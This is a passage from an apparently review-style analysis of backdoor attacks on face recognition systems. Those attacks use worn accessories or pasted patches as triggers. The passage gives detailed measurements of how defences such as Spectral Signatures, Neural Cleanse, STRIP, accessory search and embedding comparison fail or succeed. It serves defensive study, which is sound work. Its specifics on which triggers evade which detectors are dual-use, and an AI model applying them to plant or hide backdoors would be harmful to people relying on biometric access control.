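Their experiments support that classification. In one of their systems, a clean extractor matched 97.1% of pairs of different people who had the FIBA patch. After they poisoned the extractor's training data with a pattern of this kind, it matched 97.9%. The poisoning made almost no difference, whereas the small square hardly worked without it.

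The argument for calling the attack a "backdoor" is that people would use it like one. Someone plants a secret in advance, and afterwards anyone with the right object can get in. All-to-one backdoors in open-set models also need an insider to enrol with the trigger, so the two attacks would look the same to a guard at the door. *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used the term this way before Chen and colleagues did. It described a "backdoor" that enters the database when a person registers under modulated LED lights, which leave coloured stripes in the photograph. Because that attack requires pictures of the intruders in advance, Chen and colleagues consider it closer to face morphing, in which an attacker enrols a blend of several people's faces.

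An operator who finds a trained backdoor has to repair or replace the model. After FIBA, the operator can delete the insider's record to shut out everyone who relied on it, but the extractor remains just as vulnerable to the next person who enrols wearing a patch. Inspecting the training data might expose a backdoor planted with poisoned photographs, but not FIBA, because the attacker never touched that data.

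## 2020 to 2025: finding an accessory trigger

A defender can look for a planted trigger in the training photographs, the finished model or the incoming camera pictures. By 2020, researchers had published methods for all three, but had tested them only on digital triggers. Wenger and colleagues ran four of these methods on their own models, whose triggers were worn objects, and none worked reliably.

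### Four existing defences

The Chicago group considered seven defences but left out three. One had no public code, another had a public version that worked only on a standard dataset of tiny object images, and the third, Fine-Pruning, needs photographs that the owner knows are clean.

Two of the remaining four, Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, check the training photographs by running each one through the trained network and recording how strongly the neurons respond. Spectral Signatures then looks for statistical outliers, while Activation Clustering groups photographs with similar responses.

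Neural Cleanse checks the finished model. For each name, it computes the smallest single change that makes the model output that name when the change is added to a picture of any face. If one name needs a far smaller change than the others, the model probably has a backdoor.

STRIP checks each new picture by blending it with random clean photographs. The model should give an ordinary face many different names across the blends, whereas a strong trigger keeps producing the target's name. STRIP measures the spread as entropy, which is zero if the model assigns all the probability to one name and about 3.3 bits if it divides the probability equally among ten.

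The tests covered every object except the earrings, at a poison rate of 25%. For Neural Cleanse, the table gives the percentage of models it flagged. For the others, it gives the percentage of poisoned or triggered pictures they caught, with the standard deviation:

| Object | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | Neural Cleanse | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 44 ± 10 | 43 ± 26 | 60 | 34 ± 14 |
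| Sunglasses | 41 ± 7 | 47 ± 30 | 10 | 41 ± 24 |
| Tattoo, outline | 43 ± 6 | 54 ± 25 | 0 | 11 ± 7 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 44 ± 7 | 48 ± 24 | 0 | 21 ± 12 |
| White tape | 41 ± 8 | 41 ± 31 | 30 | 39 ± 17 |
| Bandana | 45 ± 9 | 42 ± 17 | 0 | 39 ± 18 |

With one model for each of the ten targets, Neural Cleanse flagged ten of 60 models. Trigger size may be part of the problem, since the method looks for small changes. *FaceHack* (2020), a study of backdoors that respond to facial expressions and photo filters, cites an earlier finding that Neural Cleanse does poorly on triggers covering more than 6% of the picture. In the study's own tests, Neural Cleanse named the wrong target for seven of eight models. But size can't explain why it missed every tattoo, since the tattoos are small.

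When the researchers set STRIP to wrongly flag 5% of ordinary photographs, it missed 59% of those with sunglasses and 89% of those with the outlined tattoo. Activation Clustering caught about half of the poisoned photographs but also flagged 58–74% of the clean ones, so a photograph it flagged was less likely to be poisoned than one picked at random.

Removing the photographs that Spectral Signatures had caught and then retraining lowered attack success by less than 2%. This may be because too many poisoned photographs remained. If the method removes 41% of about 143 poisoned photographs, about 84 are left. They make up 16% of the training set even if all the clean photographs stay in, and the Chicago curves had already levelled off at poisoning rates of 15–25%.

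### Why worn objects are hard to spot

Wenger and colleagues argue that the failures occur because the objects resemble features the model already uses. Pretraining on faces includes photographs with glasses, scarves and marks on the skin, so a photograph of someone in sunglasses activates many of the same neurons as an ordinary photograph. An artificial square resembles nothing in those photographs and stands out more. The group measured the overlap as a correlation, where 1 means the two patterns of activity rise and fall together perfectly, and found values between 0.33 and 0.86. They attribute STRIP's failure instead to the way the software blends two photographs, which makes worn objects fade but leaves bright artificial patterns visible.

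The correlations support this explanation only weakly. In the network's last fully connected layer, sunglasses had the lowest correlation, 0.33, and dots had 0.68, yet Activation Clustering caught nearly the same share of both. According to the supplementary materials, all the values came from one model with a sunglasses backdoor. If that is correct, the other five objects weren't triggers in that model, and we can learn little about backdoors from their high correlations. The 2021 results also don't include the same four defences on a model with a digital trigger, which would have shown whether the problem was the worn objects or the unusual training set.

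The training set may well have mattered, because about 77% of the photographs in the target's folder were poisoned. With genuine photographs in the minority, a method that looks for outliers under each name can single them out instead of the poisoned ones.

A later test by Dao and colleagues fits this idea. They ran eight defences against their own attack, which used correctly labelled photographs and altered only 10% of the target's pictures. This time Spectral Signatures caught 97.30% of the altered photographs, and retraining without them cut attack success from 99.7% to zero. The defence also threw out 19.77% of the clean photographs. The altered photographs contained faint noise instead of visible sunglasses, though, which could also explain the better result.

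In the same test, SPECTRE caught 72.97% of the altered photographs and Activation Clustering caught 62.16%, but the attack's success rate stayed at 99.7%. The percentages fit a set of 37 altered photographs, of which Spectral Signatures missed one, SPECTRE ten and Activation Clustering 14. Ten well-chosen photographs were apparently enough to plant the backdoor. Checks on incoming pictures did no better than in Chicago. Three of the four checks, including STRIP, caught none of the pictures with real sunglasses. The fourth flagged 79.6% of them, but also 65.3% of the ordinary pictures. The group ran all these tests with one wearer and one target.

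### Searching a collection of accessories

In 2021, at the image processing conference ICIP, Raj and colleagues presented a method designed specifically for accessories. It searches for a real object that would make the model output the target's name.

The first step computes a raw pattern $v$ that makes the model give one chosen name, $t$, to clean faces:

$$\min_{v} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\ell(f(x+v),\,t)\,\big] + \lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(v) + \lambda_2 \lVert v \rVert_1$$

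The first term is the cross-entropy of the model $f$ for the name $t$, averaged over clean photographs $x$. The middle term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours solid shapes. The last term adds up the size of all the pixel changes, which keeps the pattern from spreading over the whole picture.

Suppose a pattern changes 100 pixels by 50 brightness levels each. The last term is 5,000 however the pixels are arranged. In a solid ten-by-ten block, only the outline adds to the total variation, which is 40 × 50 = 2,000. If the pixels are scattered, each has four unchanged neighbours, and the total variation is 100 × 4 × 50 = 20,000. The total variation penalty therefore pushes the search towards patterns shaped more like an object.

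The raw pattern is a coloured smudge that nobody could wear, so the second step compares it with pictures of 50 accessories from the internet. For each accessory, the software slides the picture over the smudge at several sizes and finds the position where their pixels differ least. It then pastes the accessory there on clean faces, counts how often the model outputs $t$, and keeps the size with the highest count. Finally, it ranks the accessories by success rate.

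The researchers tested the search on their 50 one-object and ten two-object models, all with pasted triggers. The defender's collection contained similar objects but not the same ones, such as a different pair of red sunglasses. A guess therefore counted as correct if it matched the trigger's type and colour. The table gives the percentage of models for which one of the top five guesses was correct:

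| Search method | One object, 50 candidates | One object, 151 candidates | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 74 | 68 | 20 |
| Without total variation | 66 | 60 | 10 |
| Brute force | 56 | 38 | 0 |

Brute force skips the raw pattern and pastes every accessory at many places and sizes. It found the trigger in 28 of the 50 models, compared with 37 for the full method. Five random guesses from 50 objects would succeed about 10% of the time if only one object matched, so brute force still did much better than chance. The gap between brute force and the full method widened when the researchers added 101 unrelated objects to the collection, probably because brute force gives each extra object many chances to fool the model by accident.

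The version without total variation uses essentially the same first step as Neural Cleanse, and it led to the right accessory in 33 of 50 models. Neural Cleanse may therefore often find a useful pattern but fail because it evaluates patterns by their size. But the Chicago models were very different, and nobody ran the accessory search on them.

When the trigger consists of two objects, the software divides the smudge into two regions and looks for an accessory to fit one region at a time, leaving the smudge in the other. This takes 100 comparisons instead of the 1,225 needed to test every pair. It identified the right objects in only two of ten models, although in eight of ten it found a combination that worked more than 80% of the time. The defender has to specify how many objects to look for.

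These naming tests assume that the defender already knows the target. The method also needs access to the network's internals, a set of clean photographs (the group used 200) and a collection that contains something like the trigger. A custom-made trigger might not resemble anything in that collection.

### Deciding whether a model has a backdoor

An owner who doesn't know the target has to repeat the search for every name. Raj and colleagues flag a model if, for any name, the best accessory works more than 80% of the time. On ten clean and ten backdoored models, they report a true positive rate of 0.94 and a false positive rate of 0.5.

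According to the appendix, the group picked ten backdoored models at random from their 50, repeated the whole test ten times and averaged the results. The 0.94 therefore corresponds to 94 detections in 100 tests. If they made a new random choice each time, those tests covered about 45 different models, most of them more than once.

The figure is still plausible. When the researchers knew the target, the search found an accessory that worked more than 80% of the time in 46 of the 50 models, or 92%. Searching through all the names can also flag a backdoored model for the wrong name, which would raise the rate slightly. The search identified the correct target 90% of the time.

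The false positive rate is much less certain because there appear to have been only ten clean models, which were variants of the same network with a different number of neurons in one layer. If the method flagged five of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 19% to 81%.

Such a rate makes an alarm nearly useless if backdoors are rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 models have a backdoor. The method would flag about nine of them and 495 of the 990 clean models, so fewer than 2% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since only about one in 800 unflagged models would have one. Raising the 80% threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more backdoors.

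Raj and colleagues believe the high rate of false alarms shows that the method can find "inadvertent backdoors", objects that make a model name one person even though nobody planned it. They still count the false alarms as errors in their results.

The evidence is good for the models with a planted backdoor. The search found an effective accessory in 46 models but identified the right type and colour in only 37. Some accessories the attacker hadn't chosen therefore worked too, much as hats triggered the bandana backdoor in Chicago.

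The claim is plausible for the clean models, since they can also learn accidental associations, but it is untested. The search tries 50 accessories for each of 1,283 names, or 64,150 combinations, and one success is enough to flag the model. It places each accessory where the smudge is, which may be somewhere nobody would wear it, such as a moustache on the forehead. An accessory that works only in such a place isn't much of a threat. The researchers don't describe the objects that caused the false alarms, and they didn't photograph anyone wearing them.

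### Removing a backdoor without finding the trigger

Some owners may be able to disable a trigger without identifying it. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (A, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to retrain a suspect model so that triggers stop working. For each person $c$, the method averages the network's internal activations over clean photographs to get $P_c$. The vector $P_t - P_c$ points from that person towards the target $t$, which is roughly the direction in which a trigger shifts the activations for that person's face. The retraining penalises movement in that direction.

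They tested the method on models that recognized ten people, using sunglasses, tattoos and masks as triggers. The sunglasses were real and appeared in existing photographs of celebrities, while Snapchat filters added the tattoos and masks. They report that their method succeeded, while earlier methods adapted to the same photographs did poorly.

The owner needs the target's name and a small set of clean photographs, about 5% of the training data. The researchers suggest using Neural Cleanse to find the name, but this step is weak when the trigger is an accessory. In the Chicago tests, Neural Cleanse flagged only one of ten models with a sunglasses trigger. The researchers also offer a version that doesn't need the name.

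### Asking vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can look for suspicious objects without access to the face recognition model. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) showed each photograph to five commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They asked the models about stickers, unnatural make-up, noise and other signs of editing, and treated a photograph as poisoned if at least three models found any.

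The tests used 100 photographs from each of two face collections, PubFig and Labeled Faces in the Wild. The majority vote caught all ten poisoned photographs in PubFig and all 17 in Labeled Faces in the Wild. It wrongly flagged five of PubFig's 90 clean photographs and one of the other collection's 83. Because the tests included only 27 poisoned photographs, the true miss rate could still be as high as 13%. Individual models varied widely. GPT-4.1 made no mistakes on either collection, slightly better than the vote. Claude Sonnet 4 missed three of the ten poisoned PubFig photographs and flagged nearly half of the clean ones.

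The researchers used make-up and a hidden-patch attack as triggers, both added by software, but no accessories. Their question covers hats and glasses only if they look "digitally inserted or inconsistent", which real sunglasses in a photograph do not. A stricter question about any sunglasses would flag every ordinary wearer.

Looking at one photograph at a time also misses the most obvious sign of the Berkeley and Chicago attacks, that many different people appear under one name in the same glasses. A model given the whole folder might detect this immediately, but Wahida and colleagues didn't try it.

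The method can flag a photograph without clean training data or knowledge of the trigger. Its second stage is meant to repair flagged photographs by adjusting the pixels until a classifier trained only on clean data gives the correct name. The defender must therefore already have such a classifier and know who is in the picture, but a face recognition system at a door is used to find out who the person is.

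The reported 100% success in repairing photographs is also less impressive than it sounds, because the software could change each pixel by up to 55% of the full brightness range in one collection and 66% in the other. Changes that large could probably make the classifier give almost any name, whether or not the trigger was still there.

### Comparing two models' embeddings

All of these tests involved classifiers, but Unnervik and colleagues designed their method for open-set models. It runs every picture through two independently trained extractors and checks whether their embeddings represent the same face. If only one extractor has a backdoor, or the two have different backdoors, the embeddings should not match when a trigger appears, because one will resemble the victim's and the other the wearer's.

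Embeddings from different models aren't directly comparable, so the method first translates one into the other's terms:

$$s = \cos(W e_1 + c,\; e_2)$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two models' embeddings of the same picture. A short training run on about 13,000 unlabelled faces sets the matrix $W$ and the vector $c$ so that the score $s$ is high on ordinary photographs, and a low score raises the alarm.

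The researchers paired their backdoored FaceNet models with a clean or differently backdoored FaceNet, or with an extractor from the InsightFace project. The triggers were again the pasted checkerboard and square, so there are no results for accessories. The table gives the percentage of triggered pictures that the method missed, across ten combinations of models and triggers:

| Ordinary pictures wrongly flagged | Lowest miss rate | Highest miss rate |
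|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14.48 | 91.25 |
| 1% | 0.56 | 49.30 |
| 5% | 0.00 | 12.78 |

At the middle setting, the average miss rate was 22.13%. A door system that checks 1,000 people a day would raise about ten false alarms a day and miss about one in five triggered pictures. The 5% setting would catch far more triggered pictures but raise about 50 false alarms a day.

Real sunglasses could cause many more false alarms. In tests on pairs of clean models at the 5% setting, the methods flagged 13–31% of pictures containing the pasted patterns. The patterns alone evidently made the models disagree. Sunglasses may do the same, since they also change a clean model's embeddings. Testing clean pairs on faces with and without sunglasses would show how often this happens.

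The defender mainly needs a second extractor without the same backdoor. They don't need to know the trigger or the target, or have access to the training data or either model's internals. Unnervik and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to plant an identical backdoor in two models from different suppliers. That is reasonable if the suppliers collect their own photographs, but if both train on the same poisoned public collection, their models could learn the same trigger and identify the same wrong person.
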